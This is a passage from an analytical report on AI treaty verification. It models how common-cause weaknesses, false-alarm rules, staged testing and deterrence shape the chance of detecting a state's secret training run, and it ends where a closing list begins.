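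The expected floor of 0.59% is the right figure for a single violation, but it doesn't mean that about six in every 1,000 secret runs would escape through the common cause. Repeated violations would face the same layers, which either share the serious weakness or don't. The floor for every run in the series is therefore 0.1% with 90% probability and 5% with 10% probability. If a defector later revealed that one run had escaped all three layers, the probability that β is 50% would rise from 10% to about 74%, and the verifier should then expect further runs to escape more often than it had assumed.

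### A violator who searches for the weakness

The calculations so far do not account for the violator's skill at finding weaknesses. That suits an accident, which hits a shared weakness only by chance, but a state planning a secret run might spend years looking for one.

In that case, it is easier to estimate the probability of the common cause directly, without going through β. It is the chance that a weakness affecting every layer exists, multiplied by the chance that the state finds it and uses it. With a 5% chance that one exists and a 50% chance that the state finds and uses it, the floor is:

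0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The next table compares this state with one that does not search and has a 2% chance of finding the weakness by accident, and with one that searches for longer and has a 90% chance of finding it. In every case, each of the three layers has a 10% miss rate.

| Violator | Chance of using the weakness if it exists | Floor | Equivalent β | Joint miss probability, 3 layers |
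|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not search | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Searches | 50% | 2.5% | 25% | 2.54% |
| Searches for longer | 90% | 4.5% | 45% | 4.52% |

β rises from 1% to 45% across the three rows, even though the layers are the same in each. β therefore depends on the violator as well as the layers, which is the main reason to distrust a value taken from equipment records. The floor cannot rise above 5%, the chance that a weakness exists, however long the state searches.

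As with any common cause, each layer's miss rate against this violator must be at least the floor. If a layer missed only 1% of violations in a trial whose testers did not know about the weakness, it would miss about 3.5% against a state with a 50% chance of using the weakness.

A careful state might cheat only if it has found the weakness. Out of 1,000 such states, 25 would cheat and escape detection, while the other 975 would keep to the treaty. The layers would have a detection probability of zero for actual violations, even though they had deterred nearly everyone. If 10% of the other 975 cheated anyway, there would be about 122 violations and about 25 escapes, a joint miss probability of 20%. The 2.5% is still useful, but it should be quoted as the chance that a state that wants to cheat can do so through the shared weakness without being caught.

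### What searching would cost the state

A fair reply is that searching takes substantial resources and could expose the state. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on the accomplices' ability to lie undetected. A long search adds accomplices before the secret run begins. Probing a trusted cluster might also leave traces, and a failed attempt would warn the verifier.

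If there is a 40% chance that the search exposes the state in time, the floor falls to:

0.05 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

This reduction is worthwhile, but it assumes the probabilities it multiplies are independent, and they may not be. If the shared weakness depends on a small group of loyal staff who also do the searching, the search is less likely to leak.

The reply is weakest for the technical layers, because a state can test ways to evade them in private. It can buy the same chips and meters, try different disguises and keep only those that work, without the verifier knowing. Researchers ran the equal-energy attack on a single A100. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until substantial progress is made on the research problems they list. A 5% chance that those layers share a weakness today therefore looks optimistic. If the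 chance were 50%, with the same 50% chance of the state finding and using the weakness, the technical layers' combined detection probability could not exceed 75%.

The reply is much stronger for the human sources. A state cannot test in advance whether an engineer will report the run, and it may not know whether a foreign agency already has an informant in the building. It could therefore wrongly believe that it had defeated every layer. This uncertainty makes a state less likely to find a way past every layer, and it may also deter one that has worked out how to defeat the chips and meters.

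## Decide whether to add a layer, improve one or make them less dependent

A verifier with a limited budget can add layers, improve the ones it has, or make them less likely to fail together. The three layers in the earlier calculation each have a 10% miss rate and a common-cause fraction (β) of 5%. Their joint miss probability is 0.59%, of which 0.50 percentage points come from the common cause and 0.09 from separate misses. A measure that reduces only separate misses can therefore reduce the joint miss probability by at most 15%.

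As before, values without a named source are illustrative assumptions.

### Comparing the options

The table gives the joint miss probability after each change. The middle column is the starting case. The other two show the same changes with β at 1% and at 25%, the figure given earlier for a state that searches for a shared weakness.

| Option | β = 1% at the start | β = 5% at the start | β = 25% at the start |
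|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the three layers as they are | 0.20% | 0.59% | 2.54% |
| Add two similar layers exposed to the same cause | 0.10% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| Halve each layer's miss rate by removing separate misses only | 0.11% | 0.51% | 2.50% |
| Halve β, with each miss rate still at 10% | 0.15% | 0.34% | 1.32% |
| Add one layer that misses half of violations but lies outside the common cause | 0.10% | 0.29% | 1.27% |
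| Make one existing layer immune to the common cause | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.24% |

In the starting case, adding one mediocre layer outside the common cause reduces missed violations much more than adding two strong layers exposed to it. The outside layer catches half of the runs that escape the other three, whatever the reason they escaped, so it halves the 0.59% probability of escape. It would need to detect only about 15% of violations to match the two strong layers.

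A whistleblower programme is an obvious candidate, but the common cause might defeat it too. A state that confines the run to a few loyal people might avoid whistleblowers with the same plan that defeats the technical layers. If the common cause has a one in five chance of defeating the new layer, the joint miss probability is 0.34%, the same as halving β would give.

Making an existing layer immune helps even more, because that layer already detects about 90% of violations. When the common cause is present, the run now escapes only if the immune layer also has a separate miss:

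0.005 × 0.0955 + 0.00087 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Complete immunity to the common cause is hard to achieve. If the layer withstands it four times in five, the result is 0.22%, which is still the best in the middle column.

The ranking of the options changes when β is 1%, because about half the risk then comes from separate misses. Two more ordinary layers do about as well as the outside layer, and better than halving β. Nobody knows β for a treaty, so it makes sense to prefer an option that works across the range. Making one layer immune is such an option, because it comes within 0.01 percentage points of the best result in the first column and is far ahead in the other two.

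### Why better layers can disappoint

Suppose the verifier spends heavily to halve the miss rate of all three layers from 10% to 5%. If the layers were independent, only one violation in 8,000 would escape all three. But if the spending reduces only the misses unrelated to the common cause, the common cause still makes all three layers miss 0.5% of violations, and the joint miss probability falls only from 0.59% to 0.51%.

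The upgrade also doubles β, from 5% (0.5/10) to 10% (0.5/5). It removes only separate misses, so shared misses become a larger fraction of the layer's total. An analyst who kept β at 5% after the upgrade would calculate a joint miss probability of 0.26%, about half the true figure.

If the verifier then removed every separate miss, each layer's miss rate would fall to 0.5% and β would rise to 100%. Each layer would be excellent, but all three together would detect no more than any one alone.

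β can also fall while detection gets worse. If the layers deteriorated until each missed 20% of violations, with the common cause unchanged, β would fall to 2.5% but the joint miss probability would rise to 1.25%. β is therefore a poor target for a treaty's designers, who would do better to track the probability of the common cause itself.

Before paying for an upgrade, the verifier should ask which misses it would remove. A more sensitive power meter would mostly reduce separate misses, while better protection for a shared analysis cluster could remove misses from several layers at once. If an upgrade halves both shared and separate misses, β stays at 5% and the 0.26% figure is correct.

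Upgrades can also force a state to use concealment methods that take more resources, a benefit the formula leaves out. In the study by Kimpson and colleagues, one kind of concealment almost doubled the computation needed for training.

#### What halving β would take

Engineers' scoring methods suggest that halving β takes several decisions. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses a method in which experts grade eight factors from A, the worst, to E. Each grade has a score, and β is the sum of the scores divided by 51,000. It ranges from 0.1% for eight Es to 30% for eight As.

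If all eight factors start at A, raising the three most heavily weighted to E would lower β only to about 16%, while raising the five most heavily weighted to B would lower it to about 14%. Improving many factors modestly does more than perfecting a few, because the factors left at A keep their full scores. The same could be true of a treaty whose layers share several weaknesses, though the scores would not carry over.

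### False alarms and the two-alarm rule

So far, an alarm from any layer has counted as detection. That rule catches the most violations but also produces the most false accusations. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. Treating a deliberate violation as a bug is also dangerous, because a state that knows it can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear from detection.

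Suppose each of five layers has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm against an innocent state during the monitoring period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%.

If the verifier waits for alarms from two different layers, the chance of a false accusation falls to about 0.1%. The difference matters most when violations are rare. If one period in 100 contains a violation, an accusation based on any alarm would be right about 17% of the time, compared with about 91% for one based on two alarms.

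The drawback is that the verifier now misses a violation that only one layer detects. For five independent layers with a 10% miss rate, this raises the joint miss probability from 0.001% to:

0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00046, or 0.046%.

That is 46 times as high. With a β of 5%, however, the joint miss probability rises only from 0.50% to 0.54%, because the common cause already accounts for nearly all the misses and those runs go undetected under either rule.

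The bargain is much worse with fewer layers:

| Layers | False accusations, any alarm | False accusations, two alarms | Joint miss probability, any alarm | Joint miss probability, two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 0.59% | 3.05% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 0.51% | 0.82% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.54% |

With three layers, the two-alarm rule makes escape about five times as likely. A run now escapes if any two layers separately miss it, and there are three possible pairs.

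The table also shows a reason to add a fourth and fifth layer, even if they are exposed to the common cause. They barely reduce misses under the any-alarm rule, but they make it practical to wait for a second alarm. Compared with three layers and the any-alarm rule, five layers and the two-alarm rule give slightly fewer misses and about a thirtieth of the false accusations. Requiring three alarms out of five would raise the joint miss probability to about 1.2%.

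#### When the second alarm never comes

The two-alarm rule works badly with the outside layer that did well in the first comparison. When the common cause defeats the three original layers, only the outside layer can still raise an alarm, but the rule requires two. With those four layers, the joint miss probability is 0.29% if one alarm is enough and 1.8% if the verifier needs two.

A graded response avoids most of this loss. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. The verifier could then investigate the suspicious site, for example by checking a larger random sample of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. More intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown would come later.

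Suppose two alarms count as proof, while a single alarm leads to an investigation that confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. For the same four layers, the joint miss probability is then 0.45% and the chance of a false accusation is about 0.14%. If the verifier needed this confirmation even when several layers had raised alarms, about 10% of violations would escape, mostly because the investigation failed to confirm them.

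A verifier can also require repeated flags from a single layer. Kimpson's monitor of a chip's supply current raises an alarm only when it flags three out of five consecutive windows. It wrongly flags about 0.6% of windows during ordinary inference, but on the test day it raised no false alarms on that work. It still caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, because each lasted long enough to produce several flags. Requiring repeated flags filters out brief glitches but can't protect against a lasting fault in the instrument, which a second layer might.

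#### False alarms can share a cause

The 0.1% figure for false accusations relies on the same independence assumption as the original calculation of misses. A clerical error in a state's declaration or a software fault in a shared analysis cluster could make accurate chip records, power readings and network data all appear to reveal a secret run.

If 5% of each layer's false alarms come from a cause that sets off all five, that cause occurs 0.05% of the time. The chance of a false accusation under the two-alarm rule rises from 0.10% to 0.14%, and requiring more alarms cannot bring it below 0.05%. Under a three-alarm rule, a calculation that assumes the layers are independent would give 0.001%, about 50 times too low.

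The verifier should check whether two alarms come from different evidence before treating one as confirmation of the other, because two alarms based on the same faulty declaration are closer to one alarm than to two independent ones.

### Ways to make layers less dependent

In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand says that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities, such as shared designs, hardware, software, staff, procedures and locations. According to Hauge and colleagues, Norway's petroleum regulations require an operator that needs more than one safety barrier to keep the barriers sufficiently independent of each other. An AI treaty could include a similar requirement, although someone would have to define "sufficiently independent".

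**Separate suppliers** would address a flaw or hidden function in one company's equipment. In Cankaya's design, network taps compute digital fingerprints of the data leaving a group of servers. Ideally, each tap would consist of several simple devices that come from different supply chains and check one another's results. A state that compromised one supplier would still have to overcome the checks by the other suppliers' devices.

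To build trust, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same device designs, kept simple and open to inspection by both sides. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree to trust the same complex chip, and would let each side rely on its own hardware and compare the outputs. A common design concentrates expert scrutiny on one device, but any flaw the experts miss will be in every copy. Cankaya's approach is better for reducing common causes, provided that the devices actually differ inside.

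**Separate analysis** would address the compromised cluster. Cankaya proposes at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the monitored state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each receives the same evidence, and no result leaves the room until all three agree. To hide a violation, the state would have to make the verifier's cluster, and perhaps the third party's, produce a false but plausible result. The clusters must not share too much code or hardware, or one exploit might work on all of them. Disagreement triggers an investigation, so separate analysis also adds a source of false alarms.

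Three clusters still do not count as three layers, because they all analyse the evidence that the taps collected. If the state smuggles data past the taps, all three will produce matching results from an incomplete record.

Closing that gap requires **separate evidence**. Cankaya suggests memory challenges, in which the verifier asks a machine a timed question about what is in its memory. A machine that must fetch the answer from elsewhere should take measurably longer to respond. Taps record data as it is sent, while memory challenges test stored data, so a trick that defeats one may not defeat the other. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

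The verifier can also separate its checks in time. If the state has to keep the evidence behind its fingerprints, inspectors can re-examine old records with new software. A state planning a secret run would then have to defeat analysis methods that do not exist yet. Re-examination could eventually expose a violation, but it counts as detection in the running example only if it happens before training ends.

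People can also be a common cause of failure. Cankaya recommends that inspection teams include people with diverse backgrounds who watch one another, mainly to reassure the monitored state that the inspectors are not spies. This would also make it harder for that state to bribe or deceive a whole team.

### What independence costs

| Measure | Money | Confidentiality | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps from several suppliers | Extra devices for each monitored link | Only fingerprints of the data leave the site | Installation and guarding inside the data centre |
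| Three analysis clusters | Perhaps three server racks per site | Each cluster handles the state's secrets | Constant physical monitoring by both sides |
| Memory challenges | From a small change to the taps to one probe per server | Servers must answer questions about what they hold | Equipment close to the chips, and some interruption of work |
| Human sources | Relatively little new technology | Staff may reveal more than the treaty requires | Interviews need the host's permission; intelligence does not |

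#### Money

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the whole system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. These are targets, not cost estimates. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. To meet Cankaya's targets, a system monitoring those chips would have to cost less than $12 billion, and ideally less than $1.2 billion.

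External devices compare well with replacing insecure chips, but they are not cheap either. Baker and colleagues think that precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. Using one per server rack would cost less but make it easier to hide work. Buying from several suppliers would increase the cost because each design needs its own testing.

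#### Confidentiality

Each additional analysis site is another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious, because the clusters handle model weights and customer data. A cluster could also leak information by failing on purpose, since the other side would see whether a result appeared. The parties would therefore need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

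Sharing one analysis centre among many data centres would reduce the number of places to guard against espionage. But sensitive data would have to leave each site, and the common cause of failure would be larger because a single compromise could affect all the sites.

A related problem is that separate evidence paths help spies for the same reason they help verifiers. Daley points out that a series of simple attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, they might reveal its development schedule. A state that fears this will offer less data. The verifier is then less certain and has a reason to demand more access. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what each monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed, but whether this would work against a rival government is still conjecture.

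#### Access

Taps, clusters and memory probes from different suppliers would still sit in the same building, which the monitored state controls. Cankaya's design needs continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, and random inspections of the equipment. If the monitored state could keep the guards and inspectors out, it could undermine all three measures at once.

National intelligence avoids this dependence on the host state, but Baker and colleagues note that it is more adversarial and harder for third parties to check. An agency might also refuse to reveal its source for an alarm, so the least dependent layer could be the hardest to use in a public accusation.

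## Judge a claim of near-certain detection

In the earlier calculation, five layers with a 10% miss rate each had a detection probability of 99.999% if they were independent and 99.5% with a β of 5%. Either figure might be described as near-certain detection, so a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know how its advisers reached their figure and what evidence could support it.

As before, values without a named source are illustrative assumptions.

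### What the proposals claim

No published AI verification proposal appears to include a detection probability calculated by multiplying miss rates. Most claims about combined detection are qualitative, and any numbers given with them usually measure something else.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes one of the more confident claims. It concerns a state that trains a model over the internet on many small groups of chips, each below the treaty's registration threshold. MIRI would base that threshold on memory as well as computing power, which would nearly double the cost of evasion and force the state to use five times as many sites. MIRI concludes that this change, together with chip tracking, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, makes it "highly unlikely" that the operation could stay secret.

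Part of the argument is that the network would have tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, and that nobody could guarantee their silence. That is true, but it doesn't establish a high chance that someone would talk. Suppose there are 10,000 sites, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a report. If the sites are independent, the chance that none does is:

0.9995¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067, or 0.7%.

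If there is also a 5% chance that the state staffs the whole network with loyal members of its security service, the chance that nobody speaks up rises to about 5.6%. But dependence between sites can also help the verifier. MIRI points out that inspectors at one site might find evidence that links it to the others, so a single discovery could expose the whole network.

In a separate MIRI post about covert projects, the writer expects verification to find the vast majority of existing chips and guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but stresses that nobody knows. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) This is an estimate of how much hardware would escape monitoring, not of the chance of detecting a training run on that hardware.

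The same distinction matters for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the research group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

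The 98.5% is a share of chips, not a detection probability. A run on the other 1.5% would be outside every layer that works only at declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000, enough for dozens of secret runs on several thousand chips each.

In *Additional Research for Plan A* (2026), the group writes that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. A reader's comment below the post quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80% interval, so the group thinks there is a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Commenters disagree about whether the estimate already allows for detection,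 which shows how easily readers can misunderstand a figure quoted without its definition.

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues assumes that every verification tool is imperfect, so states often need to combine tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. The report rates types of agreement with words such as "yes", "maybe" and "limited" instead of probabilities, but it makes its assumptions explicit, including that states will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. A detection claim that covers only large sites would therefore fall short of the report's standard.

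Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to addressing combined detection. They correctly say that combining independent methods raises the chance of finding a hidden facility, but they do not calculate by how much. They call the limit of what intelligence agencies could achieve with all methods together "hard to estimate from public information".

| Source | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, on distributed training | Secrecy is "highly unlikely" | A verbal judgement |
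| MIRI, on covert projects | 10,000–500,000 H100-equivalents missed | Hardware outside monitoring |
| Plan A, as reported by Astral Codex Ten | 98.5% of existing chips tracked down | Coverage |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data-centre computation verifiable after five years' work | A category |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody hides them | Size of facility |
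| Teague and colleagues, on underwater sites | Layering "raises the bar substantially" | A verbal judgement |

Baker and colleagues' phrase "largely independent" is another verbal judgement. It would be wrong to credit their paper with a figure such as 99.999%, although someone else could easily derive one from the phrase by assigning each layer a miss rate and multiplying the rates.

### What a clean report is worth

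Before the treaty takes effect, the verifier asks how likely the layers are to catch a violation. Afterward, when it has a report with no alarms, it wants to know how likely it is that the other state is cheating anyway.

The answer depends on how likely a violation seemed beforehand. Call that probability *p*, and suppose that an innocent state never sets off an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a violation after a clean report is:

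*pQ* / (*pQ* + 1 − *p*).

Here *Q* is the joint miss probability. Take a prior probability of 10% and five layers with a miss rate of 10% each. If the layers are independent, *Q* is 0.00001, and the chance of a hidden violation is:

0.1 × 0.00001 / (0.1 × 0.00001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0000011, or 1 in 900,000.

With a β of 5%, *Q* is 0.00501, and the chance is about 1 in 1,800. The next table shows how the two calculations diverge as more layers report nothing.

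| Layers with nothing to report | Chance of a hidden violation, independent | Chance of a hidden violation, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 640 |
| 3 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 1,800 |

A chance of 1 in 1,800 is still much more reassuring than 1 in 10, but most of that improvement comes from the first two layers, and the fourth and fifth add very little. A verifier that assumed the layers were independent would be far more confident after five clean reports than after three, although the last two reports hardly justify any more confidence.

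The chance of cheating that remains after a clean report also depends on the verifier's prior. If the verifier put the chance of cheating at 50% before the report, a clean report from the same five layers with a β of 5% would reduce it to about 1 in 200.

The formula fails if the state's decision to cheat depends on whether it can avoid detection. In the earlier example of 1,000 careful states, only the 25 that had found a shared weakness cheated, so all 1,000 produced clean reports. A clean report therefore leaves the chance that a given state is cheating at 2.5%.

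### When silence is suspicious

In these calculations, another clean report never makes a violation more likely. It can do so when honest behaviour normally produces some alarms.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) describe this effect in *Too good to be true*. One of their examples is an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a suspect. Witnesses make mistakes, so if many of them all choose the same person, it may be more likely that the parade steered them than that they all remembered correctly. Another is a test that cryptographers repeat to check that a large number is prime. In theory, each repetition makes an error less likely, but a computer fault could spoil all of them. Gunn and colleagues found that some analyses had understated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

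A treaty's layers would produce false alarms too. Suppose each of five layers has a 1% chance a day of flagging some minor anomaly at an honest site, independently of the other layers and of other days. Over a four-month period of 120 days, the chance that an honest site produces no flags at all is:

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%.

Now suppose a cheating state has a 0.5% chance of having a trick that makes every layer report normal readings every day. With the same 10% prior, the chance of a violation after 120 days of complete silence is:

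0.1 × 0.005 / (0.1 × 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.0024) ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

The perfect record has nearly doubled the verifier's suspicion. The trick is unlikely, but honest silence is less likely still.

The result depends on the assumed rate of false alarms, and it would disappear if the layers hardly ever raised one. It still suggests that a verifier should record minor anomalies as well as serious alarms, so that it knows how many to expect in an ordinary month. The verifier could also send test signals through each layer at times the monitored state cannot predict. A trick that blocks everything would block these too, and the verifier could notice that they were missing.

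### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very small calculated probability may say less about the world than the chance that the calculation contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) make this argument in *Probing the Improbable*, using safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main example. An assessment might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but that figure applies only if the underlying theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound. The overall probability has to include the case in which they are not:

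P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

For the treaty, the "disaster" is a missed violation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the independent calculation is flawed because the five layers in fact always fail together. Their joint miss probability would then be 10%, the same as for one layer. The overall figure is:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.00101, or 0.10%.

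A 1% doubt about the method therefore raises the chance of a missed violation to about 100 times the original 0.001%. The chance of this flaw would have to be at most 1 in 10,000 for the doubt to add no more than another 0.001%. Few analysts could claim that much confidence in a calculation based on guessed miss rates.

The result is almost the same as the joint miss probability for a β of 1%, because a 1% chance that all misses are shared has the same average effect as certainty that 1% of them are. Someone who rejects the beta-factor model but has some doubt about independence therefore still ends up with a floor on the joint miss probability.

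The argument applies to the 99.5% figure as well. If there is a 5% chance that the layers always fail together, a joint miss probability of 0.5% becomes:

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

The detection probability falls from 99.5% to 99.0%. This correction is much smaller than the one for the independent calculation because the 99.5% already allows for some shared failure. An analyst who has averaged over several values of β, including very high ones, may have already included this doubt, in which case adding it again would count it twice.

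### What testing could support

The parties could avoid some of these assumptions by testing all the layers together. A team would stage violations without telling the people who run the layers, and the verifier would count how many went undetected.

If the true joint miss probability is *Q*, the chance of catching all of *n* staged violations is (1 − *Q*)ⁿ. To support a claim at 95% confidence, the verifier needs enough tests that a stack with a worse miss probability would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

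(1 − *Q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small values of *Q*, the number of tests is about 3 divided by *Q*.

| Claimed detection probability | Staged violations needed, with every one detected |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | About 300,000 |

A single miss would raise the requirement for 99.5% from 598 tests to about 950.

Running this many tests would be hard if each staged violation lasted four months and occupied thousands of chips. At ten tests a year, a programme would take about 60 years to support a claim of 99.5% detection and 30,000 years to support 99.999%. Shorter tests would cost less, but they measure the chance of detection over a shorter period. Testing each layer separately is more realistic. About 300 tests would measure a 10% miss rate to within three or four percentage points, but inspectors could learn how often the layers fail together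 only if the tests exposed all of them to the same violations.

A perfect detection score should also be reported with its sample size and test conditions. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for satellites is based on a program that found every facility in its sample above that size and missed the four below it. Finding all the facilities in a sample of 30, for example, would support a detection probability of only about 90%. That figure would apply only to similar facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site.

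#### Testing for the shared weakness

The larger problem is that staged violations reveal a shared weakness only if the testers know how to exploit it. If they don't, the layers could catch all 598 staged runs and still miss a state that knows how. The statistical formula assumes that the next violation comes from the same population as the tests, but a real violator chooses its method.

It may be more useful to pay people to look for the weakness directly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one exists, and an expert team would have a 50% chance of finding it. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a weakness exists falls to:

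0.05 × 0.50 / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

A second failed search, by a team with the same chance of success but different methods, would bring it down to 1.3%. Two failed searches would therefore lower the floor more than hundreds of staged runs by people who did not know where to look. But if both teams overlook the same kind of flaw, the second search would lower it much less.

Harack and colleagues suggest a larger version of this idea, in which states would develop the verification technology openly, invite other governments, companies and the public to examine it, and pay substantial prizes to anyone who finds an important flaw. They think that even the United States and China might miss something if they worked alone or only with each other. But a government planning to cheat can read the same designs, and it might offer more than the prize for an unreported flaw.

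### Ten attempts with the same trick

It is natural to expect that a state that keeps cheating will eventually be caught. Suppose it attempts ten secret runs, each with a 0.5% chance of escaping. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all ten escape would be:

0.005¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻²³.

That calculation is wrong if the 0.5% comes from a lasting weakness. A state that can deceive a shared analysis cluster this year can probably deceive it next year, unless someone replaces the cluster. The state either has a trick that works or does not, so the chance that all ten attempts escape detection is about 0.5%, the same as for one attempt.

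The average number of escapes is the same in both cases, at 0.05 per ten attempts. They differ in how the escapes are distributed:

| | A fresh 0.5% chance each time | One lasting weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten attempts escapes | 4.9% | About 0.5% |
| All ten escape | 10⁻²³ | About 0.5% |
| Average number of escapes | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A lasting weakness makes it less likely that any violation escapes detection, but if one does, later attempts probably will too. With five layers and a β of 5%, a state that has escaped detection once has a 99.8% chance of escaping again with the same method. A state unsure of its method might therefore test it first with a small violation that it could explain away.

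The verifier can reduce this risk by changing the layers between attempts. If each round of new equipment, software and staff had a 50% chance of breaking the trick, the chance of ten escapes in a row would be:

0.005 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Changing the layers doesn't improve the chance of detecting the first attempt, and new equipment can bring new flaws. But it can help detect later attempts, which is a reason to replace shared components on a schedule instead of waiting for evidence that they have failed.

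### When 99.5% is enough

The best objection to this argument is that a treaty may not need a 99.999% chance of detection. A state deciding whether to cheat weighs what it would gain against what it would lose, and a 99.5% chance should deter almost any state.

Let *D* be the detection probability, *G* the gain from undetected cheating and *L* the loss if the state is caught, both measured against complying. The state's expected return from cheating is:

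(1 − *D*) × *G* − *D* × *L*.

Cheating does not pay if this is below zero, which means:

*D* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, any detection probability above 50% is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, the verifier needs about 91%, and if it is 100 times the loss, about 99%. A cap of 99.5% is too low only when the gain is more than 199 times the loss, which would be an extraordinary ratio for most agreements between states.

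This reply implies that negotiators who argue over the third decimal place are wasting their time. It is a strong reply, but it depends on the floor being as low as 0.5%. If the floor is 2.5%, as in the earlier example of a state that searches for a weakness, cheating becomes worthwhile once the gain exceeds 39 times the loss. An equally determined state might have a 25% chance of escaping detection by today's technical layers alone, in which case the gain needs to exceed only three times the loss.

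#### What happens after an alarm

The condition also assumes that every detected violation leads to the loss *L*. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis stops at detection and leaves open what response would follow or what would make it a deterrent. If other states respond to only some detected violations, and a state that goes unpunished keeps its gain, *D* must be the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response once a violation is detected.

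| Chance that detection leads to punishment | Largest *G*/*L* deterred, *D* = 99.5% | Largest *G*/*L* deterred, *D* = 99.999% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 199 | 99,999 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even a 10% chance that a detected violation goes unpunished makes the difference between the two detection probabilities almost irrelevant. A government worried about deterrence would then gain more from a credible plan for responding to alarms than from another verification layer.

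MIRI expects the response to be severe, and its proposal allows for enforcement ranging from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. It argues that leaders who saw superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival would be willing to carry this out, which would make *L* very large. But a state that shared this belief would see little to gain from a secret project, because it would expect the project to kill its own population. Deterrence matters most for a state that does not share the belief and thinks that a secret lead in AI would bring lasting military dominance. Such a state might see a gain hundreds of times larger than the loss from sanctions.

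#### What the state believes

Deterrence depends on the detection probability a state expects when it decides whether to violate the treaty. The 99.5% figure applies only to a state that does not know whether it has a way past every layer. A state confident that it has found one does not expect to be caught, so no penalty will deter it.

#### When one escape is too many

Some people think that a single undetected project to build superintelligence could be catastrophic. On this view, deterring most states is not enough, because the chance that any violation escapes detection is what matters. If 20 states each made one attempt, with an independent 0.5% chance of escaping detection, the chance of at least one escape would be about 10%. If deterrence reduced the number of attempts to two, it would be about 1%. Deterrence still helps a great deal, but the floor on each attempt's chance of escape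 matters however large the penalties are.

A treaty could also try to limit what an undetected project achieves. According to Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project using smuggled chips in the Plan A scenario could not keep pace with the projects that operate openly. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar point about declared sites, where the last resort is to shut down the whole facility. Neither approach needs a detection probability closer to certainty. But the Plan A argument requires a good estimate of how many chips are hidden, and a shutdown helps only if someone checks that the chips stay off, perhaps with the same meters and inspectors.

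### What a credible claim includes

A claim about combined detection should give enough information for someone else to repeat the calculation:

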